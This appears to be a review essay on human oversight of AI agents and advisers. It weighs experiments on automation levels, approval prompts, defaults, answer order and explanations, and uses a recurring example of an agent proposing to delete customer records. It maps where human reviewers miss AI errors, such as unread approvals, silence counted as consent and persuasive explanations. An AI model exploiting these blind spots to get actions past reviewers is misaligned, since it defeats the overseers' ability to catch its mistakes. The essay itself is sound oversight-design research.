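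Mitchell and colleagues recommend limits on what an agent may do alone, automatic checks for whatever a machine can verify, and review of related changes together. People would then not have to approve every step and could save their attention for decisions that need judgement. The remaining disagreement is about what a person needs to be "in a position to intervene". A stop button and a clear log would not have helped a developer who had forgotten that warranty claims sit in a separate database. To preserve that kind of knowledge, Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly switch between doing the task with AI and doing it without, but they do not estimate how much practice is enough. The practice would also take up some of the time that the agent saves.

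## Choosing which role to give the system

Nobody seems to have run an experiment in which people review the same proposals, with the same mistakes, from an AI that either advises or acts, and in which there are enough mistakes to compare detection rates. A company choosing between these roles therefore has to rely on older experiments on automation, a few small studies that come close, and its own estimate of how much harm a mistake would do.

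### What happens when a more automated system fails

Automation researchers describe a "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a machine does, the better the work goes while the machine is right and the worse it goes when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend this claim in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. It rests mainly on a 2014 meta-analysis, which three of them co-wrote, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

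Few of those experiments reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis worked with rankings. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation from low to high and people's results from worst to best. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Leaving ties aside:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

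Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people do best with medium, next best with high and worst with low. People do better with more automation in two of the three pairs and worse in the other, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. A tau of 1 means that every increase in automation improved the result, and −1 means that every increase made it worse.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
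|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages show how consistently results moved in one direction, but not how far they moved, so a company can't use them to predict how many errors its staff will miss. Results also varied considerably between experiments. With more automation, performance after a breakdown got worse in five experiments, stayed about the same in three and improved in one. Awareness fell in five, did not change measurably in four and rose in two.

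The harm seemed to be greatest when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. Six experiments compared these two kinds of system. The average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six measured this, so the evidence is much weaker than it appears from that figure. The proposed explanation for the harm is that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it.

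If the finding is right, the important distinction is between an AI adviser that only provides information, such as a list of customers by date of last purchase, and one that recommends an action, such as deleting 1,200 of them. The company could then lose much of the benefit of human judgement once the system starts making recommendations, before it is allowed to delete anything.

But in these experiments, a breakdown meant that the machine stopped altogether and people had to take over. This tests whether people can still do the job, not whether they would notice a plausible wrong recommendation, which is harder to spot than a stopped machine. The results for awareness come closer to measuring scrutiny, since some of the experiments counted the wrong instructions that people followed and the events they overlooked. Those results were also more mixed.

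Some designers hope to avoid the problem by choosing a middle level of automation. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, tested several levels in a complex control task and suggest that a middle level can provide much of the benefit of the highest, and may be cheaper and simpler. In the meta-analysis, though, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

### Does the effect hold for experts?

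Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants who were not students (military personnel in two, air traffic controllers in one and airline pilots in one). More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and made no measurable difference in the other two. Three of the four measured awareness and one measured performance after a breakdown, but none found an effect on either.

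The meta-analysis tested whether expertise changed the pattern and found no sign that it did, but it included so few experiments on experts that it could easily have missed a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews followed realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with different levels of automation. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and their performance during failures did not measurably change.

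Wickens and colleagues object that the wrong thing failed. The computer guided crews through their procedures and kept working throughout, while a valve in the simulated plant failed to close. It would not be surprising if a working aid helped people to deal with a faulty valve. They also raise several other problems:

- The awareness measure asked which readings were important, but not what those readings currently were.
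- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between good days and bad ones.
- Each condition had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

For someone reviewing an AI's proposals, the objection about the valve matters most. The crews never received a wrong instruction from the computer, so nobody knows whether they would have caught one. This weakens Jamieson and Skraaning's case against the lumberjack effect, but it doesn't show that the effect applies to experts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for complex work.

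Language models add another difficulty. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that they can take over all four stages of a task at once, for untrained users. It describes the older findings as coming only from trained operators in narrow fields. Experimenters did teach participants the task first, but most participants were students. The evidence therefore comes mainly from people who had learned a simple task a few hours earlier, and they are unlike both an engineer supervising a coding agent and a member of the public using a chatbot.

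### Keeping or giving up the last step

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) compared two roles more directly. Twelve pilots in a flight simulator had to follow a set path, correct any light or gauge that left its normal range, and destroy targets on the ground. Each target was a cube, a sphere or a pyramid, and each shape required a different weapon.

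In one six-minute run, the computer found each target, selected a weapon and fired it. In another, it left the firing to the pilot, who had to check the target and the weapon first. The computer selected the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets in both runs.

Pilots who kept control of firing reacted to the lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds, compared with 3.81 seconds when the computer fired, but they followed the flight path less accurately. Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. A reader could accept his results and still disagree, because the choice depends on whether reacting about half a second faster matters more than following the flight path accurately, and Hancock accepts that this trade-off is hard to judge.

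The planted errors were too easy to catch to show which role got more scrutiny. When the computer fired, only one pilot failed to notice the wrong weapon. With 11 catches out of 12, the 95% range for the catch rate is about 65% to 99%, so the two roles could differ a lot or not at all. Errors were also easier to catch than they would be for someone supervising an agent through hundreds of actions, because the pilots had only six targets to follow and knew they would have to report how many the computer had destroyed correctly.

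*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, compared similar roles on a website for exam registration. Of the 160 people who started the task, some chose their exams by hand, some received a suggestion they could edit, and some received a finished selection they could accept, reject or replace. People in both AI groups intervened fewer times than those working by hand, partly because the project counted changing a field as an intervention even for people filling in the form themselves. The share of people who intervened at all did not differ measurably between the groups. The project recorded how often people changed the AI's choices, but not whether they caught the wrong ones.

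There is some evidence that agents do better with a person involved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together outperformed agents alone. These results are a reason to keep people involved, but they aren't evidence that people catch dangerous actions, since people can also help an agent by explaining what they want or supplying missing information.

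### What people prefer

People accept machines more readily as advisers than as decision-makers, according to Bigman and Gray (2018) and Jussupow and colleagues (2020). Similarly, in a survey of 206 airline pilots, the pilots strongly preferred automation that waits for approval, most often citing control as the reason. When time was short, their workload was high or the task was less critical, they were more willing to let it act unless they stopped it.

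It makes sense to save one's attention for critical tasks, but it's harder to judge which role is best under time pressure. In Olson and Sarter's simulator, pilots who could refuse the automation's actions missed more conflicts when they were short of time, so approval protected them least when they would have been most willing to give it up. Supervision by exception might not have protected them better, since a busy pilot may also fail to step in. The survey recorded only what pilots preferred, so it can't show how well they would check in either role.

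Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested both what people prefer and how they check estimates, and they summarise the experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to use short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources were equally accurate on average and gave almost identical estimates for each profile.

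Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. When they could adjust the estimate, this rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues had similarly found that people accept an algorithm more readily when they can adjust its estimates.

The students' adjustments reduced accuracy overall. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust the worst estimates, they tended to make smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the students failed to act as an emergency brake.

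This may not have been carelessness. If a student's profile looks weak but the student did very well in the test, the model will make a large error, and a person reading the same profile will probably make it too. Letting people overrule a system does little good if they have no better information than it does.

A company that wants its staff to accept an AI system therefore has good reason to make the system an adviser or to let people change its output. But the company would need other evidence that people will catch the system's mistakes.

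### Giving some cases to the AI and some to people

The AI doesn't need to have the same role in every case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a method for deciding which cases to automate and which to pass to people. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false:

1. The AI gives each statement a probability, x, of being true. These probabilities have to be calibrated, so that 80% of the statements it rates at 80% really are true.
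2. Researchers show people x along with the statement and record how often they judge such statements correctly. This share is V(x).
3. They compare it with the AI's own accuracy. If the AI always picks the likelier answer, it will be right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
4. The AI decides alone wherever its accuracy is higher than V(x). People decide the remaining cases.

If V is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, people should see the AI's exact probability for the cases they decide. Telling them that one statement has a 40% chance of being true and another a 60% chance then leads to at least as many right answers as telling them 50% for both. If V has a different shape, it may be better to give people less precise information, for example because they stop trying when the AI is confident.

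Agarwal and colleagues estimated V by asking 1,501 American adults to check 30 statements each. GPT-4o, a leading model when they ran the experiment in 2024, supplied the probabilities. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The estimated V was roughly convex.

When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 81%, people were estimated to be right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. When it put the chance at 57%, people were estimated to be right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI. The best rule was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to let people decide the cases in between.

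A second experiment, with new participants, tested the rule against other arrangements. The researchers calculated the figure for the AI alone from its probabilities. The times are averages over all statements, counting zero human time for those the AI decided.

| Who decides | Correct answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
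| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | None |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Having the AI advise people on every statement was slightly less accurate than using the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the statements it was confident about and leaving the rest to people was more accurate than either, and took less than half as much human time as having the AI advise on every statement. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the remaining statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

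Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's reluctance to follow the AI mainly to overconfidence in their own information. When participants in the first experiment said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

The method assumes that V depends only on the probability people see, not on which cases the AI has already taken away. This was nearly right, as predictions from the first experiment's results were within 1.6 percentage points of the accuracy of all five policies in the second. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people.

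A company would need to be careful about applying the rule to deletions, because nobody checks the cases in which the AI is confident. The test also counted every mistake equally, whereas deleting an active customer is usually much worse than keeping an old record. Suppose it costs $120 to restore a customer whom the company should have kept, and $1 to keep a record that it should have deleted. If x is the chance that a record is safe to delete, deletion has the lower expected cost only when

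(1 − x) × $120 < x × $1

which means that x has to be above about 99.2%. Sixty of the 1,200 customers have warranty claims, and the AI can't tell which, so a calibrated system would put the chance at 95% for all of them. Under the original rule it would probably delete them all. With these costs it would not, because deleting a record would cost $6 on average and keeping it would cost 95 cents. The company should pass the records to someone who can look in the support database if that person's time and remaining mistakes cost less than 95 cents a record.

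This works only if someone has measured the 5% error rate. If the system reports 99.9% for every customer because none has bought anything for seven years, the same mistake will get through. Calibration needs a sample of past cases with known correct answers, much like a seeded-error test.

The best division of work will also change as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues forecast the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by combining the new model's probabilities with their earlier estimate of V, without running another experiment. People would still decide a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and the result would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A company whose division of work was right two years ago may now be using people's time for almost no gain.

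The AI can also decide separately instead of advising a person. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. In a reanalysis of their ten datasets, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

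This arrangement was better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong:

| | Separate judgements compared with AI advice |
|---|---|
| AI right | 10.4 points more accurate |
| AI wrong | 11.9 points less accurate |

The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. But people who had already given an answer rejected wrong advice in 80% of disagreements, while the second person sided against a wrong AI in only 47%. A company that mainly wants to prevent a rare, expensive mistake might therefore do worse with separate judgements, even though it would get more right answers overall.

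### When approval is worth its cost

An agent's commands rarely come with a calibrated probability of being harmful. A company can still work out whether it is worth having a person approve them, if it can estimate a few averages:

- e is the share of proposals that are wrong.
- d is the detection rate.
- L is the average loss when a wrong proposal goes through.
- r is the cost of reviewing one proposal.
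- f is the share of right proposals that reviewers refuse.
- k is the cost of refusing a right proposal.

Without approval, the expected cost of each proposal is e × L. With approval, it is

e × (1 − d) × L + r + (1 − e) × f × k

Approval is therefore worthwhile when the losses it prevents are larger than the costs it adds:

e × d × L > r + (1 − e) × f × k

Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong. A reviewer who costs $120 an hour spends 30 seconds on each proposal, which costs $1. The reviewer also refuses 2% of the right proposals, and each refusal costs $20 in delay, which adds 0.98 × 0.02 × $20, or $0.39. Review therefore costs $1.39 per proposal. These figures are invented, but the first two detection rates below come from Anthropic's study of permission prompts. The first is for commands after 50 or more prompts, and the second is for all commands.

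| Detection rate | Loss above which approval is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | $1,390 |
| 13.6% | About $510 |
| 60% | About $116 |

Requiring approval makes sense for a command that could cause $2,000 of damage, even if the reviewer catches only one mistake in twenty, but not for a command that could cause at most a $50 repair, at any of these detection rates. When reviewers catch more mistakes, approval becomes worthwhile for less damaging commands, so a company that doesn't know its detection rate can't tell which commands need approval.

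Restoring the sixty customers at $120 each would cost $7,200, so approval pays for itself if reviewers catch at least 1% of such mistakes. But they might catch none, because the prompt in this example shows only a date, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study saw a plainly dangerous command. If also showing the warranty claims doubled the review time but raised the detection rate to 60%, each review would cost $2.39 and prevent an average of $86.40 in losses.

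The company could also reduce the loss from the mistake. If a good backup cut it from $7,200 to $100, approval would no longer be worthwhile at any of the rates in the table, and the agent could act first and be checked later.

Running an automatic check first also changes when human approval is worthwhile. The check in Anthropic's study blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. With a similar check, only about 0.2% of the proposals that reached the reviewer would be wrong. If the reviewer caught 13.6% of those, approval would be worthwhile only when a mistake would cause a loss above roughly $4,700. That threshold would be higher if the mistakes that got past the check were harder for a person to spot.

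The average loss is easy to underestimate. Suppose a wrong proposal usually costs $100, but one in a thousand destroys a live database and costs $1 million. The average loss is then about $1,100, which makes approval worthwhile at a detection rate of 13.6% but not at 5%. A company that has not yet had the expensive accident would put the loss at $100 and turn off the approval prompts. It would do better to keep requiring approval for commands that can reach the live database.

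The same reasoning applies to keeping the AI as an adviser. If a clerk needs ten more minutes to delete the records by hand than to approve the command, the extra work costs $20. With a 2% error rate and a loss of $7,200 per error, this is worthwhile only if working by hand raises the detection rate by at least about 14 percentage points. It might well do so if the clerk has to open each customer's file and can see the warranty claim there, but probably not if one button deletes all 1,200 records.

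## How wording and order change deliberation

After a company chooses a role for its AI system, it still has to decide what the person sees and when. It can show the clerk a fact about the 1,200 records or an instruction to delete them. It can reveal the system's suggestion before or after the clerk has formed a view, and it can treat the clerk's silence as a yes or a no. These choices don't change the system's accuracy, but they can change how much thought people give its proposals.

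### Describing the situation or naming an action

A cockpit status display reports a condition, such as ice on the aircraft, while a command display shows the pilot what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared the two in a study of 27 pilots, of whom nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in which the aircraft ran into icing. The researchers varied whether the display was right, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

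Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information was accurate, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those who had no display. The harm was especially large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the system is perfectly reliable.

A likely reason is that a pilot who reads about ice still has to work out a response, and may notice along the way that something doesn't fit. A command removes that step. This matches the meta-analysis of automation experiments, in which harm was greatest once the machine selected the action. But describing the situation only partly protects pilots, since wrong descriptions also left them worse off than no help.

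Advice that names a specific action can have drawbacks even when it is right. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At some critical moments, a computer either revealed the best move or only flagged the moment as important. In some games the players had no help.

Players who were shown the best move gained most at that moment, but made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves. A flag helped less at first, but players also played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of being shown the move from a flag alone, while weaker players often needed more explicit help.

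The computer's chess advice was highly accurate, so the experiment can't show whether players would have caught a bad move. Also, a system can only flag what it identifies as important. The company's system would not flag the sixty customers with warranty claims, and a clerk who is used to flags may take the absence of a flag as a sign that all is well.

A recommendation can also change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. A judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail them may face more criticism if it goes badly than if there had been no recommendation. At the costs used earlier ($120 to restore a wrongly deleted customer and $1 to keep an old record), a clerk should keep any record with more than about a 0.8% chance of a warranty claim. If refusing a correct recommendation to delete also costs the clerk $10 in explanations to a manager, the $1 becomes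 $11 and the threshold rises to about 8.4%. Sixty of the 1,200 customers, or 5%, have claims. A clerk who knew only that rate would keep the records if there were no recommendation, but delete them if the system recommended it, on the same evidence.

### Recommending an answer or setting out the evidence

An AI system can also withhold its answer and help a person test several possibilities. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared the two approaches in a study of 290 people in the UK, who judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were misleading clues. The researchers prepared the AI's help in advance with GPT-4 and set its accuracy at 70%.

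One group worked without help. Three groups saw a recommendation: one saw it alone, one with an explanation, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainties but saw no recommendation. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

The groups did not differ measurably in accuracy or in sensitivity. They did differ in their criterion for saying that the theme was present:

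| Help | Change in criterion compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

A recommendation therefore made people more inclined to say "yes". But "yes" meant that the theme was present, which was only sometimes the AI's answer, so the result is not evidence that people accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

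A lower criterion can be better or worse, depending on the task. The baseline criterion was about 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. If their sensitivity had been 1, an illustrative figure, they would have recognised 25% of the real themes and wrongly accepted 5% of the false ones. A recommendation with an explanation would have raised those figures to 37% and 9%. That trade-off could be good for someone looking for safety defects but terrible for a detective naming suspects.

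People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different, so experts may be as open to this shift as anyone else. The people who explored evidence without a recommendation improved their sensitivity most between the two halves, so they may have learned more. They also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. A company would pay for about two-thirds more time without a measurable gain in accuracy, at least at first.

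The system doesn't have to treat every case the same way. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, let an algorithm recommend yes, recommend no or stay silent. They divide the value of its recommendations into two parts:

value = result if people always followed the algorithm + gain or loss when they depart from it

Designers who train a system only to be right ignore how people respond to its advice. In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. People did best with an algorithm built on the assumption that they follow advice only when they are unsure. With its help, they did better than both people alone and the best algorithm alone. To build something similar for the deletions, the company would need to know where its clerks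 go wrong without help, and a record of which customers were dormant would not show that.

### Answering before or after seeing the proposal

People who see an AI's answer first may never form one of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely analyse each suggestion, and instead form a general idea of how good the system is and follow it accordingly. They tested three "cognitive forcing" procedures, which are meant to interrupt this habit:

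- People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- People gave their own answer, saw the suggestion and could then change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI named the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. In the comparison groups, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a note about the AI's confidence when it was unsure.

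| Picking the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing procedures cut overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the wrong suggestion. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on wrong suggestions must have come with a loss on right ones. The averages imply that people followed right suggestions about 72% of the time when they saw them immediately and 67% with the forcing procedures. On these rough figures, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more cautious.

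The three procedures did not differ measurably, so a company can't conclude from this study that writing down a first answer works better than a 30-second delay.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the effective designs least, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing procedures more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though both differences could be due to chance. The main evidence for dislike is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. This could be because effective procedures annoy people, or because people who trust a system follow it more.

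The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to replace.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists examine 40 X-rays of dogs and judge whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's findings and could revise.

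| | Saw the AI's findings at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that a finding flagged by the AI was present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The accuracy figures cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, because the correct answer is more certain for those. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings were more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right. If the averages are taken at face value, seeing the AI's findings at once gives more correct answers unless the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI was right about 94% of all findings in this study. These differences are uncertain because the study had only 19 radiologists, and a missed disease may matter far more than a false alarm.

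The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed. An independent first answer can therefore protect people from a wrong proposal without making them examine it, since they may just be defending what they have already written.

The extra step didn't measurably slow the radiologists, as both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, but they found the AI less useful when they answered first. The effect of order seems to depend on how urgent the finding is. When the AI flagged something that did not need urgent care, radiologists agreed with it in 76% of cases if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the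 radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. An earlier experiment by Fogliato with members of the public found no effect of order.

Making advice available only on request may not be enough to preserve independent judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, although the advice was usually wrong. This happened whether people had to ask for the advice or saw it by default. When accuracy was not rewarded, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it, but they got fewer right and felt more confident. Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. For a reviewer, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer, because it sends the case to someone who can check the support database.

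### What silence means

People tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. For example, more employees join a pension scheme when their employer enrols them unless they object. Changing a default takes effort, people may read the default as a recommendation, and they often feel less responsible for harm they allowed than for harm they caused. Some never see that they are being asked to decide. For any of these reasons, people could let an AI system make a mistaken deletion if it will go ahead unless they cancel it.

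Simple arithmetic shows when the default matters most. Suppose a person checks a share a of all proposals, and accepts a share q of the wrong ones they check. They also approve a share u of the proposals they haven't checked, by clicking "yes" out of habit. If nobody cancels a proposal unread, the share of wrong proposals that take effect is

when a proposal needs a yes: a × q + (1 − a) × u

when a proposal needs a no: a × q + (1 − a)

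Requiring approval, rather than letting proposals take effect unless someone rejects them, lowers the share of wrong proposals that take effect by (1 − a) × (1 − u), where a is the share of proposals checked and u is the share of unread proposals approved. Suppose a clerk checks half of the proposals and accepts 40% of the wrong ones after checking. If the clerk never approves anything unread, 20% of wrong proposals take effect when approval is required and 70% when it isn't. If the clerk approves 90% of unread proposals, the figures are 65% and 70%, so requiring approval achieves very little. Requiring approval also blocks the same proportion of unread proposals that are right, which delays that work until someone looks at it.

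This calculation assumes that people check equally often and equally well in both versions, which an experiment would need to test. Nobody seems to have presented the same AI proposals, some of them wrong, in two versions that differ only in whether a person must approve a proposal for it to go ahead or reject it to stop it. A few studies with simulated drones come close.

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four drones that attacked targets on the ground. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At one level, the computer recommended changes to the schedule and the person fired the weapons. At the highest level, the computer displayed a warning up to 30 seconds before firing, then fired unless the person cancelled. Commanders sometimes withdrew a target and announced this only in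 a chat window.

People who could only veto the system's shots destroyed more of the withdrawn targets than those who received recommendations, despite scoring highest on questions about what was currently happening. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias. But the whole study had only eight wrong strikes, and the differences between levels of automation were not statistically significant. People with the least automation, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these mistakes than those with recommendations, so the veto can't be the whole explanation. The system also proposed different things in the two versions, a new schedule when it made recommendations and a shot when people could only veto.

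*Effect of pilot and air traffic control experiences* compared management by consent with management by exception in a drone simulator and found no significant differences in performance, workload or awareness. These general measures don't show how many wrong proposals people would have caught.

In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern looked at how often people leave a proposal unanswered. Six pilots each controlled a simulated drone in busy airspace. When a collision warning sounded, the system proposed a new altitude and adopted it after five seconds unless the pilot rejected it. Pilots responded to 96% of the warnings, in an average of 3.45 seconds, although silence would have had the same effect as accepting. People may therefore rarely rely on a default when proposals are urgent and arrive one at a time. Every proposed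 altitude followed the warning system's instructions, and no version required pilots to approve a proposal before it took effect, so the study can't show whether more mistakes get through when silence counts as acceptance.

Explicitly approving an action also doesn't prove that a person scrutinised it. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance let through 148 actions that went beyond the assistant's task, including 133 that they had approved when asked.

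### What explanations do to overreliance

Designers often add explanations in the hope that people will spot faulty reasoning. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that richer displays of the AI's advice made people agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong:

| | Simplest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |

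Their d′ barely changed, from about 0.3 to 0.4, but accuracy still rose by about five percentage points because the AI was right three times out of four. For every 100 decisions, the richest display led people to accept about seven more right answers and two more wrong ones. It would be the better display unless accepting a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as refusing a right one, and in the records example it does 120 times as much.

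Professional knowledge offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not much. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people did worse with its suggestions than without them, whether they saw a bare label, a written reason or highlighted text. With a bare label, tutors were wrong on 66% of these questions and the public on about 76%. When people saw only written reasons, the two groups did not differ measurably.

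People may take the presence of a reason as a sign of competence and not examine its content, which is one explanation Buçinca and colleagues discuss. A reason can also be true but omit something that matters to the decision. "None of these customers has bought anything for seven years" is an accurate explanation of the proposed deletion, but a clerk could check every date without learning about the warranty claims.

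Giving people reasons why the AI might be wrong seems more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people overrelied on the AI less when they saw these counter-explanations than when they saw ordinary explanations. It proposes showing counter-explanations only when a person's trust is high, because they could otherwise lead people to reject good advice. To give a useful counter-explanation, the system or its designer needs some idea of what the system may have missed.

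### One proposal in four versions

Suppose the clerk gets the same list of customers and purchase dates each time, and the company would otherwise just write "Delete these 1,200 records." Here is what the evidence predicts for four alternatives:

1. **"These 1,200 customers have bought nothing for seven years."** The icing experiment suggests that a gap in the system's information will do less harm than it would with an instruction to delete, though it may still do some. The clerk has to work out what to do, and an inexperienced one may need more help.
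2. **"Are these customers dormant? For: no purchases in seven years. Against: purchase dates do not show other business with the company."** The word-puzzle experiment suggests that the clerk will judge by roughly the same standard as without AI and take perhaps two-thirds longer. It gives no reason to expect better detection from the format itself. The "against" line may help more, because it hints at where to look.
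3. **"Which of these customers should we keep? Answer first, then see the system's recommendation."** The clerk will probably accept fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones, and will rarely revise the first answer. Answering first won't save the sixty customers if the clerk looks only at purchase dates, as the system did.
4. **"The system will delete these 1,200 records at six o'clock unless you cancel."** All sixty customers with claims will go if the clerk is away or doesn't read the notice. If the clerk does read it, there is no good evidence on whether they will check more or less carefully than with a recommendation.

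Adding "The system has not checked the support database" would probably help more than any of these format changes, because it gives the clerk a specific reason to look there. The clerk could use that information in all four versions.

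## What stakes and time pressure do to scrutiny

Even a clerk who knows that the system has not checked the support database may decide not to look there, because looking takes time and a mistake may seem unlikely or unimportant. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort against benefit in roughly this way, often unconsciously, whenever an AI system gives them an answer. On this account, people overrely because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. If so, changing the effort or the benefit should change how often people check, and overreliance is not a fixed flaw in human thinking.

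### When a check is worth the effort

One simple way to write the account uses four quantities. Suppose a reviewer believes that a proposal has a chance p of being wrong and that a check would reveal the mistake with a chance d. If accepting a wrong proposal would cost the reviewer L, and the check costs c in time and effort, then checking is worthwhile for the reviewer when

p × d × L > c

This resembles the company's rule for requiring approval, but it uses the reviewer's beliefs and the consequences for the reviewer. A deletion that costs the company $7,200 may lead to nothing worse for the clerk than an awkward conversation.

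Higher stakes increase L, so they should lead to more checking. Haste should lead to less checking. It increases c, because a minute spent on one proposal is no longer available for the next, and it may also reduce d, because a hurried check finds less. But if the reviewer has no way to find the mistake, d is close to zero, and raising the stakes gives little reason to check.

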